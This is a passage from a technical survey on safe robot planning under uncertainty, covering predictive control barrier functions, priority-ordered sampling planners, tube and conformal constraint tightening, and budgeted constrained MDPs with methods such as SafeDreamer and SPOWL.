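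- The machine starts where $h_{\text{PB}}\le\alpha\gamma$, with $\gamma$ chosen so that $h_f$ can still fall from any value up to $\gamma$.

The planner also has to find the smallest possible slacks, not just a local minimum, which is difficult to ensure for nonlinear systems. The proof doesn't bound how long recovery takes, and the system may violate constraints before it recovers.

Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated an unstable linear system and a car, starting both from the edge of the region covered by the proof. The car's planner used a horizon of 50 steps of 0.05 seconds each. All the paths they show returned to the safe set. They did not run ordinary softening from the same states, so the examples don't measure how often it would have failed.

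Didier and Zeilinger (2025), in *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems*, point out that the method requires two optimisations per cycle and that insisting on the smallest violation leaves little freedom to save fuel or make a lane change comfortable. They combine the two optimisations into one and require only that the total slack fall by a chosen share of the reduction the old plan would achieve. Their proof also covers disturbances of known maximum size. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, also guarantee recovery under bounded disturbances, using a single optimisation and a control-invariant set computed in advance.

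### TierCEM: priorities in a sampling planner

When the planner PECTS runs out of safe samples, its recovery mode maximises a single safety score. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues instead build a priority order into the cross-entropy method (CEM). Each constraint in their planner, TierCEM, has a margin that is positive when a candidate sequence meets the constraint. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw candidate sequences around the current mean.
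2. Remove those that fail the highest-priority constraint, then those that fail the next one, and so on.
3. If a constraint would remove every remaining candidate, keep them all and rank them by how little they violate that constraint at their worst step. Ignore all lower priorities for this round.
4. If some candidates pass every constraint, rank them by their margin on the lowest-priority one.
5. Use the best candidates as elites, as in ordinary CEM.

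After the last round, the planner returns the best elite. Task progress can be one of the constraints. Consider four candidates for a robot whose lane runs through a forbidden region:

| Candidate | Progress margin | Forbidden-region margin | Lane margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

When the constraints are ordered progress, region, lane, TierCEM removes D and then A. Neither B nor C stays in the lane, so it ranks C first because C leaves the lane by less. When the order is progress, lane, region, only A remains after the lane check, and the robot crosses the region. If progress comes last, D is the only candidate that meets both spatial constraints, and the robot stays where it is.

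The fallback applies only to the current samples. TierCEM checks all the constraints again in the next round and may then find a plan that meets them.

### Stalling or relaxing: the two-dimensional test

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested this situation with a simulated point that could stop at any time. To reach the goal, it had to leave a lane or cross a forbidden region. Each planner drew 1,200 samples per round for ten rounds, planned eight steps ahead and carried out four. The table shows the number of runs out of 20 for each order. Both orders put progress first.

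| Planner | Region above lane: reached goal | Entered region | Left lane | Lane above region: reached goal | Entered region | Left lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Feasibility first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-weight penalties | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Hand-tuned penalties | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The feasibility-first planner, Wen and Topcu's constrained CEM, broke no constraint but never reached the goal. TierCEM also stalled when the researchers put progress last. With equal weights, the planner always reached the goal but broke the higher-priority constraint in 20 runs under one priority order and 11 under the other. Raising the common weight did not help. The point entered the region in every run at weights from 0.05 to 2, and at a weight of 5 it reached the goal in only 2 of 20 runs.

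Hand-tuned penalties matched TierCEM when the higher-priority constraint had 25 times the weight of the other. When it had only 2.5 times the weight, the planner broke it in 1 run under one priority order and in 15 runs under the other.

TierCEM avoids these weights but still needs tuning. Reducing the initial variance of its samples from 1 to 0.75 cut its successes from 5 of 5 to 2 of 5 under one order and to none under the other. With the smaller variance, carrying out all eight planned actions before replanning restored the successes, but the point entered the region in 4 of the 5 runs that were supposed to avoid it. The shape of the surroundings also affected the results. With two overlapping forbidden regions, TierCEM reached the goal in 8 of 10 runs and entered a region in 2, even though avoiding the regions had priority over the lane.

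### Push-T: pushing a block

In Push-T, a simulated round tool pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. The tool should stay in a lane and avoid a forbidden region that covers part of the lane. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran each planner 20 times with exact simulator states. They then repeated the test using DINO-WM, a learned model that predicts image features, together with networks that estimate violations and distance to the goal from those features. The table gives the block's final distance from the goal in pixels and the share of time steps with a violation.

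| Planner | Exact: distance | In region | Outside lane | Learned: distance | In region | Outside lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, region above lane | 20.6 | 0.5% | 64.8% | 58.0 | 10.4% | 66.4% |
| TierCEM, lane above region | 22.3 | 44.0% | 10.3% | 45.3 | 54.3% | 3.2% |
| Feasibility first | 21.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 105.1 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Equal-weight penalties | 17.3 | 19.5% | 15.3% | 21.6 | 34.8% | 19.9% |
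| Penalties favouring region | 15.0 | 1.2% | 71.7% | 46.5 | 12.0% | 79.2% |
| Penalties favouring lane | 18.1 | 29.9% | 11.7% | 14.9 | 47.4% | 26.4% |

Reversing TierCEM's order changed which constraint it violated most in both versions. With exact states, however, the feasibility-first planner got the block as close to the goal as TierCEM did, with almost no violations. The constraints therefore did not conflict, and TierCEM's frequent lane violations were unnecessary. TierCEM may have excluded slower routes that met both constraints because it required every short plan to make progress.

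When the goal was farther away, the feasibility-first planner's final distance from it rose from 21 to 88 pixels, while TierCEM's rose only to 31. TierCEM still left the lane in more than half of the time steps.

With learned predictions, TierCEM protected the higher-priority constraint less reliably when that constraint was the forbidden region. It broke the lane constraint far less often than planning with penalties that favoured the lane, but left the block three times as far from the goal. The feasibility-first planner barely made progress. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues link this partly to the use of 300 samples instead of 1,200, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned model.

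Another two-dimensional test examined prediction errors separately. Random errors in the safety margins made the robot stop short of the goal, because a single pessimistic estimate is enough to reject a path. A wrong dynamics model led to violations in 3 of 5 runs. Consistently optimistic safety margins could also cause violations, but the test did not include that case.

In a version of Push-T where the tool could meet both constraints, reversing their order made almost no difference. Treating them as a single hard constraint also gave nearly the same results as TierCEM.

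### Should progress ever come before safety?

A planner that puts task progress first is designed to let the robot break a safety constraint. This is usually the wrong priority for a hospital robot, because a late delivery is better than a collision. In the two-dimensional test, TierCEM sent the point out of the lane or through the forbidden region in every run, even though the point could have stopped without breaking any constraint.

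TierCEM lets the designer choose the order, so progress doesn't have to come first, and a ranked list is easier to inspect than a set of penalty weights. But the designer is then responsible for deciding which constraints are safety requirements and which are preferences. For example, a constraint based on a painted lane may be a preference, but one that protects a region with people in it is a safety requirement.

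The three orders in the two-dimensional test put progress either above both spatial constraints or below both. A designer could instead put the forbidden region first, progress second and the lane third. The robot would then leave the lane to reach the goal, but would stop if every sampled route crossed the region. This order still relies on accurate predictions and on the robot's ability to stop. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues say that safety-critical uses would need separate guarantees.

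A strict order also does not limit the size of a lower-priority violation. In the tests with momentum, the body strayed between 4.5 and 9.2 units outside a lane 1.6 units wide. A designer can cap the violation with a hard constraint, but must then decide what the robot should do when no plan meets the cap.

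## How can constraints hold when the learned model is wrong?

A planner can allow for model errors by keeping its predictions some distance inside every limit. If that distance is at least as large as the error, the real machine also stays within the limits. The difficulty is finding a distance that is large enough to be safe but leaves the machine room to work.

### Random disturbances and ignorance

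A gust of wind that pushes a drone off course is a random disturbance. It differs each time, and no amount of data will make the next gust predictable. If the drone's model has the wrong mass, its prediction errors come from ignorance of the dynamics. These errors repeat, so the drone can reduce them by learning from its own flights.

Errors from a wrong model add up differently from random noise. Suppose a robot's wheels are smaller than its model assumes, so each step adds 0.1 m of position error in the same direction. After 25 steps, the error is 2.5 m. If each step instead adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the errors partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m. A planner that treats model error as random noise can therefore leave a safety margin that is far too small.

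### Tubes and constraint tightening

An existing error can also grow by itself. A drone that tilts slightly more than predicted, for example, drifts further from its predicted path at each step. Let $r_k$ be the largest possible distance between the predicted and real states after $k$ steps. If the dynamics multiply an existing error by at most $L$ and each step adds at most $w$, then

$$r_{k+1}=L\,r_k+w,\qquad r_0=0.$$

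With $L=1.2$ and $w=0.1$, the radius is 0.1 after one step, then 0.22, 0.364, 0.537 and 0.744. The sets with these radii around the predicted states form a tube that contains the real path whatever the errors are. If the real limit is 10, constraint tightening lowers the limit on the fifth predicted state to $10-0.744$, or about 9.26. After 20 steps, the radius would be 18.7 and the tightened limit would be negative.

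This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the machine carries out a fixed list of actions without correcting any errors. A tube-based planner adds a feedback rule to each planned action:

$$a_k=\bar a_k+K(s_k-\bar s_k),$$

where $\bar a_k$ and $\bar s_k$ are the planned action and state, and $s_k$ is the real state. If feedback cuts the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5, the radius after five steps is about 0.19, and it never exceeds 0.2. The limit then only has to fall from 10 to 9.81.

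Feedback uses some of the actuators' range. If one unit of action moves the state by one unit, cutting the factor from 1.2 to 0.5 takes 0.7 units of action per unit of error, or up to 0.14 in total. The planner has to tighten its action limits by 0.14, or the actuators may be unable to deliver the correction.

### Dividing a risk over the plan

A tube for the worst case ignores how likely that case is. Li, Li and He (2021), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties*, point out that this can make a planner overly cautious. They use chance constraints instead. In one dimension, with a growth factor $L$ under feedback and a disturbance variance $W$, the variance of the error follows

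$$v_{k+1}=L^2v_k+W.$$

If prediction errors are normally distributed, a plan that stays 1.645 standard deviations inside a limit has a 5% chance of breaking it. If the hospital robot's predicted distance from a person has a standard deviation of 10 cm, it must plan to stay about 66 cm away for a 95% chance of actually staying at least 50 cm away.

That risk applies to one step. To limit the risk for a ten-step plan to 5%, the planner can allow 0.5% per step. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is 5%. The required margin rises from 1.645 to 2.576 standard deviations, and the planned distance from 66 to 76 cm.

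An equal split is almost exact if the errors are independent, since each step could then have a risk of 0.51%. It is too cautious if the errors move together. For example, if the robot's distance sensor is wrong by the same amount throughout the plan, either all ten steps are safe or none are, so the original margin of 1.645 would be enough.

A normal distribution has no largest value, so Li and colleagues prove only that the next optimization problem has a solution with some probability. They also relax the plan's starting point when necessary, much as Köhler and Zeilinger do.

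### Where the error bounds come from

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from its values at similar inputs. Each prediction has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near existing data and large elsewhere. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use a Gaussian process to learn the difference $g$ between a simple physics model and the real machine. With high probability,

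$$|g(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

for every state and action at once. The factor $\beta$ depends on the amount of data, the measurement noise, the accepted risk and a known limit on the complexity of $g$. The designer has to supply that limit, and the bound can fail if it is wrong, for example because a wet patch changes the friction more abruptly than expected. Standard Gaussian processes also become slow with large datasets because their computing cost grows with the cube of the number of data points.

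An ensemble of neural networks, like the one in PECTS, can use much more data. But networks with similar designs and training data can make the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement doesn't bound the error.

Conformal prediction derives a bound from past errors, whatever kind of model made the predictions. The designer sets aside $n$ calibration cases that the model has not trained on, measures the error in each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an accepted risk $\alpha$, the bound is the error at position

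$$\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The error in a new case is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among the others, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most $\alpha$.

With a 5% risk and 19 calibration cases, the bound is the largest of the 19 errors. With fewer cases, the formula requires a rank higher than the number of errors, so there is no finite bound. Splitting the risk over ten steps leaves 0.5% per step, which needs at least 199 cases. The designer can avoid the split by recording only the largest error along each trajectory, so 19 trajectories are enough. That single bound applies to every step, so it can be too wide for the early ones unless the designer first rescales the errors.

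*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses this method to compare a simple model's trajectories with real ones. It tightens the constraints of each new planning problem by the resulting bound. Any plan that meets the tightened constraints in the simple model then meets the original chance constraint on the real system.

### When the planner changes its own data

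Exchangeability can fail once the robot uses the bound. Suppose the hospital robot collects its calibration data while driving slowly. The model's errors are small, so the safety margin is narrow and the planner begins to choose faster routes. The model's errors are larger at higher speeds, and the old bound no longer covers them. New data from fast driving would widen the margin, which would slow the robot down and make the data out of date again.

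*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the same circularity with pedestrians, whose behaviour changes with the robot's. It updates the policy repeatedly and enlarges the bound to cover the resulting change in behaviour. The surroundings can also change independently of the robot. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density and visibility as examples, and uses a more robust form of conformal prediction inside MPC.

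Another correction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This requires the density ratio, or how much more likely each case is under the new policy than under the old one. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), that ratio is hard to estimate when there are many variables. Its method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits the ratio directly. If no trajectory may become more than ten times as likely, a failure risk of 0.5% under the safe policy can rise to at most 5%. This limit means the robot can change its behaviour only gradually.

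### How optimisation finds the model's mistakes

A check that is reliable for any one plan can also fail when a planner chooses among many candidates. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes such a check for a robot that handles a bottle. A learned model predicts the probability of a spill at each step of a proposed movement, and the robot switches to a fallback controller if any of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. Conformal calibration limits the chance that the check passes a movement that would cause a spill.

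Suppose the check misses 1% of unsafe candidates. If a policy proposes one unsafe movement, the check will almost certainly stop it. But if a planner generates 1,000 unsafe candidates, about 10 will pass. Unsafe candidates often score well because they take shortcuts, so the planner may rank one of those 10 above every safe plan. The chance that the robot carries out an unsafe plan can then be close to 100%, and it increases as the planner draws more samples.

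Predicted rewards have a similar bias. If 1,000 plans are equally good and their prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring plan looks better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations on average.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures this effect in planners that use CEM or MPPI with learned models that predict features. In three settings, the final plan failed on 52%, 16% and 7% of the problems that a plan from some round of the search would have solved. Further optimisation had improved the predicted result while making the real one worse. Forcing the actions into a permitted range reduced the first share to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second at 16%. These were task failures, but a planner that relies on learned safety predictions can exploit their errors in the same way.

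*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes the problem to action sequences that differ from those in the training data and lead the model into unfamiliar states, where its errors are large and accumulate. The paper's remedy is to run the planner's sequences, record what really happens and continue training the model on the results. On a real robot, this would mean carrying out some of the misleading plans.

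The Gaussian process bound avoids the selection problem because it covers all states and actions at once. If the assumptions about the unknown function are correct, the bound holds for the chosen plan no matter how many plans the planner compares. An ordinary conformal bound covers a new case only if it was chosen without regard to its prediction, so it may not hold for the plan the planner selects.

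### A complete scheme from 2019

Koller and colleagues combine a Gaussian process, a tube and a fallback plan. They assume that no random disturbances act on the machine, that the planner knows the machine's exact state and that the bound on $g$ is correct. They also assume a backup controller that keeps the machine within its limits forever once it enters a safe region.

The planner encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and calculates the tube as follows:

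1. Start with the measured state.
2. Move the centre of the ellipsoid to the next predicted state, and stretch or shrink the ellipsoid according to a linear approximation of the dynamics.
3. Enlarge the ellipsoid to cover the remaining errors. If $l$ is the largest distance from its centre to its edge, the error in each state variable without feedback is at most

$$\beta\sigma+L_g\,l+\tfrac12L_h\,l^2,$$

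where $L_g$ limits how quickly $g$ can change and $L_h$ limits the curvature of the physics model.

4. Repeat for each step, and require every ellipsoid to lie within the limits and the last one to lie inside the safe region.

The safe region acts as a terminal set. If the planner finds no new plan in the next cycle, the machine carries out the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The machine stays within its limits throughout its operation with probability at least $1-\delta$. This single probability covers all the predictions because they depend on the same unknown function, whereas an ordinary chance constraint allows a new risk at each step.

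A safety plan can be short because a racing car needs little time to brake, but choosing the right speed for a bend requires looking further ahead. The planner therefore also computes a longer performance plan, which uses ordinary estimates instead of guaranteed bounds. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the machine takes the most promising action from which it can still return to safety.

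Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that had to move along a rail while balancing a pole. The goal was at 2.6 and the rail ended at 3. They repeated each test six times, with eight learning episodes of 50 steps per test. They compared a planner that had a two-step safety plan with one that had only a performance plan with chance constraints. The cost is the average in the last episode, excluding failed runs.

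| Steps in performance plan | Chance constraints only: failed runs | Cost | With safety plan: failed runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With the longest performance plan, the safety plan prevented every failure and raised the cost by only about 7%. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the tube. Koller and colleagues attribute the failures at five steps to the planner not accounting for later consequences, and those at 15 steps to it having no fallback when it found no feasible plan.

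The tests also did not meet all the conditions of the proof. The researchers set $\beta$ to 2 because the theoretical value can be too cautious, and they designed the backup controller using the true dynamics, which would not be available to a real learning agent. Zero failures in 48 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

### Learning a drone's unknown parameters

Sometimes the designer knows a robot's equations of motion but not all the numbers in them, such as its mass. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for this case. It represents the unknown values by a set of possible values called particles. After each measurement, the planner moves the particles towards values that fit the robot's motion while keeping them spread out.

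To test a candidate sequence, the planner draws $P$ parameter values from this belief and simulates the sequence with each one. It records the smallest safety margin along each path, so the conformal calculation covers the whole plan without splitting the risk over its steps. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine values. Most tests use ten. With the margins ranked from largest to smallest, the formula then selects number $\lceil 11\times0.9\rceil=10$, the smallest, so the sequence passes only if it is safe with all ten values.

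The planner uses these results to improve two plans in parallel. It optimises the nominal plan for the task, with a large penalty for sequences that fail the test, and the backup plan only for the safety margin. The robot carries out the first action of the final nominal plan if that plan passes the test, and the first action of the backup plan otherwise. The planner also searches for new nominal plans around the backup plan, which helps when all the samples around the old nominal plan become unsafe.

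The guarantee assumes that the particles represent the true probabilities of the parameters. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of particles can misrepresent them and suggest more robust conformal methods for future work. Their published algorithm uses the same ten values to search for a plan and to check the result, so the chosen plan may suit those values better than others. Checking the plan with new values would remove this bias. The robot also uses the backup action without requiring it to pass the test.

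One simulated task was to balance a pole on a cart, with masses up to 10% above or below their usual values. The other was to fly a drone in a circle below a height limit, with its mass and resistance to rotation differing by up to 50%. The table gives the number of safe runs out of 100 and the tracking error.

| Planner | Cart: safe | Cart: error | Drone: safe | Drone: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
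| MPPI with the true parameters | 100 | 0.56 | 100 | 0.15 |
| MPPI with the usual parameters | 64 | 1.37 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Robust MPPI without learning | 100 | 5.57 | 74 | 0.41 |
| MPC with a Gaussian process | 100 | 0.73 | 78 | 0.38 |
| Parameter-Robust MPPI | 100 | 0.59 | 100 | 0.17 |

Robust MPPI planned for the full initial range of parameters throughout. On the cart, this was safe but increased the error almost tenfold compared with Parameter-Robust MPPI. On the drone, it was less safe as well, because the planner could not find actions that stabilised drones with such different parameters. Allowing for more uncertainty can therefore reduce safety if it leaves no workable plan.

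The backup plan helped most when the drone could detect height limits only within 40 cm, raising the number of safe runs from 86 to 95. When the drone knew all the limits in advance, the number rose from 97 to 100. Raising the required safety probability from 80% to 99% increased the number of sampled parameter values from 5 to 100. Computing time rose only from 9.2 to 11.4 ms because a graphics processor ran the simulations in parallel.

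Vahs and colleagues also flew a real drone carrying a weight on a cable. The planner started with only a range of 30 to 90 cm for the cable's length, which was actually 52 cm. The drone hit no obstacles. After one lap, it had learned enough to fly under one obstacle, and after two laps it began to fly over another. When the model left out air resistance, the planner overestimated the cable's length and the drone never took these shortcuts. The wrong equations made the drone too cautious in this case, but underestimating the length could have caused a collision.

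### Checking a plan against many possible models

A planner can also sample complete models of the dynamics instead of parameter values. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) draws $M$ possible models from a Gaussian process and requires the agent to meet its safety constraint in each one. As data arrive, the method adjusts the sampled models to stay within the Gaussian process's error bounds.

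The constraint limits the expected total safety cost of an episode to a budget $d$. If at least one sampled model is within a distance $\zeta$ of the real dynamics, a slightly smaller budget compensates for the remaining model error. The reduction is proportional to $\zeta$ and to the square of the episode length, so an episode twice as long needs four times the reduction.

If each sample has a probability $q$ of being close enough, the chance of having no close sample is at most $\delta$ when

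$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

For $q=10\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, 29 samples are enough. But a sample has to be close in every state variable, so with four independent variables and a 10% chance of being close in each, $q$ falls to 0.01% and the requirement rises to almost 30,000 samples.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget. The proof also requires a known limit on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that limit.

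The experiments used 30 sampled models to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The planner, a version of CEM, stayed within the budget in every episode of both tasks. When it applied the constraint only to the average model, it exceeded the budget in both. The researchers did not check that 30 samples met the theoretical requirement. They also drew a new random prediction at each step instead of following one sampled model through the whole plan, and they enforced the constraints through fixed penalties. The results therefore support testing a plan against several models but do not confirm the theorem.

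A version for larger problems replaces the Gaussian process with five neural networks and trains a policy instead of searching for action sequences, but it has no formal guarantee. After initial training on 25,000 steps of data from a safe but slow policy, it chose actions for a physical scale-model racing car 60 times a second. The safety cost was the energy lost in collisions with tyres, and the budget allowed minor contacts. Over 75 episodes with each of three random seeds, the car earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the budget. A variant that used only the networks' average estimate of the cost had higher safety costs.

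### Caution and exploration

A cautious planner avoids states where its predictions are uncertain. It then collects no data there, so the uncertainty remains and the planner keeps avoiding them. Learning a more accurate model widens the permitted range. If new data reduce the error per step in the earlier tube from 0.1 to 0.05, the limit at step five rises from 9.26 to 9.63.

Koller and colleagues tested deliberate exploration on a simulated pendulum that falls over if it tilts too far. In each of 300 rounds, the planner chose the state and action with the most uncertain outcome from which it could still guarantee a return to the safe region. With a one-step safety plan, it could explore only states next to that region. Plans of up to four steps let it explore further. At five steps, the tube became so wide that the planner could rarely guarantee a return, and exploration slowed. The best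 plan length would probably increase as the model improved.

The drone learned without special exploration. Its mass affects every manoeuvre, so data from ordinary flight improved predictions everywhere. The competing planner, which used a Gaussian process, had to learn about each region separately. Vahs and colleagues suspect that it learned more slowly because a slightly different path on the second lap took it back into unfamiliar states.

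Many learning agents receive extra reward for visiting uncertain states, but the size of this bonus is hard to choose. Vignola and colleagues instead require each trajectory to meet a minimum expected uncertainty as well as the safety constraint. If the most rewarding safe behaviour already provides enough information, this requirement changes nothing. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet this minimum. In the pendulum task, the agent reached good performance sooner than one that spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. But if the minimum was too high, exploration ended early and performance suffered.

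Safe exploration also depends on the safe policies the agent starts with. The theorem guarantees a nearly optimal result only among policies the agent can reach from these through gradual changes that are all safe. The hospital robot might be able to cross a hall safely either at walking pace or by a very different, faster route. If every behaviour in between risks a collision, it may never discover the faster route.

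## How can a short plan respect a safety budget for a whole episode?

The hospital robot may block the lift doors for no more than ten minutes over a whole shift, but a planner that checks only the next few seconds cannot tell whether the robot will stay within that limit.

### A budget on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent receives a reward $r$ and a separate safety cost $c$ at each step. The cost might be 1 whenever the robot blocks the doors and 0 otherwise. With $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, a policy $\pi$ has the expected totals

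$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\big],\qquad G_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_0+\gamma_c c_1+\gamma_c^2 c_2+\dots\big].$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest $G_r(\pi)$ among those that meet

$$G_c(\pi)\le d.$$

The budget $d$ limits the expected total cost over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. If the discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ are below 1, they reduce the weight of later steps. With $\gamma_c$ at 0.99, 25 violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps have a discounted total of only about 2.5, so a designer who wants to allow them would have to set $d$ to about that value.

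A limit at every step is much stricter than a budget for the whole episode, because it forbids even one violation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CMDP can represent such a limit by sending the agent to a permanent failure state, with a heavy penalty, after any violation.

Because the budget applies to an average, a policy can meet a budget of 25 with a cost of 0 in half the episodes and 50 in the other half. Such a policy can even be the best one. Suppose the robot can work carefully, for a reward of 10 and no cost, or quickly, for a reward of 30 and a cost of 50. Its best policy under this budget is to choose each with probability one half. The expected reward is then 20 and the expected cost is 25, but half the episodes have a cost of twice the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy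 in a CMDP may have to randomise in this way.

### Why a short plan cannot simply take its share

Suppose the budget is 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps and the planner looks 15 steps ahead. An equal share of the budget is

$$25\times\frac{15}{1000}=0.375.$$

One violation counts as 1, so the planner rejects every plan with a predicted violation. The robot may wait outside the lift indefinitely, although blocking the doors for one step would use only 4% of its budget.

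Allowing each plan to use the full budget of 25 doesn't work either. A 15-step plan can use at most 15, so every plan passes, and the robot could block the doors at all 1,000 steps.

With either limit, the planner also does not count costs beyond the horizon, so it can reach a state where it can no longer avoid a violation, like the cart that could not stop in time.

### Accounting for the rest of the episode

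The planner can track the remaining budget by subtracting each cost as it occurs. If the robot has used 22 units by step 600, it has 3 left for the last 400 steps. This limits the actual total in each episode instead of the average over many. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. But even with this information, a planner with a short horizon may use the whole budget early and later reach a state where every option has a cost.

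A cost critic estimates what happens after the plan ends. It is a neural network that predicts the total future cost $V_c(s)$ from a state $s$ if the agent continues with its current policy. Ignoring discounting, the planner can then require

$$\text{cost so far}+\text{predicted cost of the plan}+V_c(s_H)\le d.$$

Suppose the robot has already used 10 of the 25 units in its budget. One plan blocks the doors for one step, which adds a cost of 1, and ends where the critic predicts a further cost of 12. The total is 10 + 1 + 12 = 23, so the planner can accept it. Another plan adds no cost during its own steps but ends in a crowded corridor, where the critic predicts a cost of 20. The total is 10 + 0 + 20 = 30, so the planner rejects it.

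The agent can also adjust a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost. It maximises $r-\lambda c$ and updates the price after observing the total cost $C$ of an episode:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(C-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With $\alpha=0.01$, an episode that costs 40 against a budget of 25 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15. A fixed penalty weight would stay the same however often the robot exceeded its budget.

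In the earlier example, careful work scores 10 and fast work scores $30-50\lambda$, so the two are equal at $\lambda=0.4$. When $\lambda$ is below 0.4, the robot always works fast, which incurs a cost of 50 and raises $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.4, the robot always works carefully, which incurs no cost and lowers $\lambda$. The robot therefore switches back and forth, with an average cost close to 25. The update above adds up past excesses over the budget, and PID Lagrangian reduces the switching by also responding to the size of the latest excess and to sudden increases in cost. Both methods react only after the robot has incurred the cost.

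### SafeDreamer: scaling up the cost of a plan

Planners that work from camera images often use a learned world model, which predicts compressed features, called the latent state, and the reward and cost of each step.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, combine such a model with constrained CEM, which prefers feasible samples and falls back on those with the lowest cost. Their planner samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and improves them over six rounds. To compare a short plan with the budget, it scales the plan's cost up to the length of the episode:

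$$\frac{\text{episode length}}{15}\times\text{predicted cost of the plan}<d.$$

For an episode of 1,000 steps, this rule scales a single predicted violation up to about 67. The budget in the image-based tasks was 2, so the rule effectively forbids any violation that the model predicts with confidence. Huang and colleagues did not set the budget to zero because the learned models can predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state. With a budget of zero, the planner would then find no acceptable plan.

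Scaling up a plan's cost does not account for hazards beyond its last step. In a task with moving obstacles, a planner with a 15-step horizon struggled to stay safe even though it used the exact simulator. The researchers attribute this to the planner's lack of a cost critic. A second version of SafeDreamer keeps the scaled limit but ranks the plans that pass it by reward minus $\lambda$ times long-term cost, estimated by a critic. In a task with many obstacles, this version was more cautious than the one that ranked plans by reward alone.

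A third version uses the world model only to train a policy, which then acts without planning. This version produced the paper's main result, a 94.3% lower cost than the earlier method LAMBDA at a similar reward. That result is evidence for safe training inside a world model, not for checking action sequences while the robot acts. The planning version earned more reward than the trained policy among moving obstacles. But in a box-pushing task, the policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly, which the planners had difficulty finding.

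### SPOWL: improving on a safe policy

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) argue that a fixed limit on predicted cost suits only part of the learning process. Their method, SPOWL, trains a policy for safety and uses that policy's predicted cost as the limit for each plan.

SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, a planner with a learned world model but no safety constraints. Its plans cover only three steps, and critics estimate the reward and cost that follow. The policy learns with an adaptive multiplier and a target of 0.1 for its estimated future cost. At each time step, SPOWL chooses an action as follows:

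1. The policy proposes several three-step sequences, and the planner draws others at random.
2. The world model and critics estimate the total reward and cost of every sequence. The cost estimate is
$$J_c=\sum_{k=0}^{2}\gamma_c^k\,\hat c_k+\gamma_c^3\,\hat Q_c(z_3,a_3),$$
where $\hat c_k$ is the highest cost predicted by an ensemble of models. $\hat Q_c$ is the average of several cost critics for the latent state $z_3$ and action $a_3$ at the end of the plan.
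3. The planner calculates the average reward and average cost of the policy's sequences. It keeps only sequences with at least that reward and at most that cost, and prefers those with the highest reward. If none qualify, it keeps the policy's sequences.
4. It samples again around the sequences it kept. After several rounds, it takes the first action of one of the best sequences.
5. The critics compare this action with the policy's action. SPOWL carries out the planned action only if its estimated reward is at least as high and its estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise, it carries out the policy's action.

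Suppose the policy's sequences have an average reward of 20 and an average cost of 4. A plan with a reward of 22 and a cost of 3 passes. A plan with a reward of 30 and a cost of 5 fails because its cost is above the average. A plan with a reward of 18 and a cost of 1 is the safest of the three, but it also fails because its reward is below the average.

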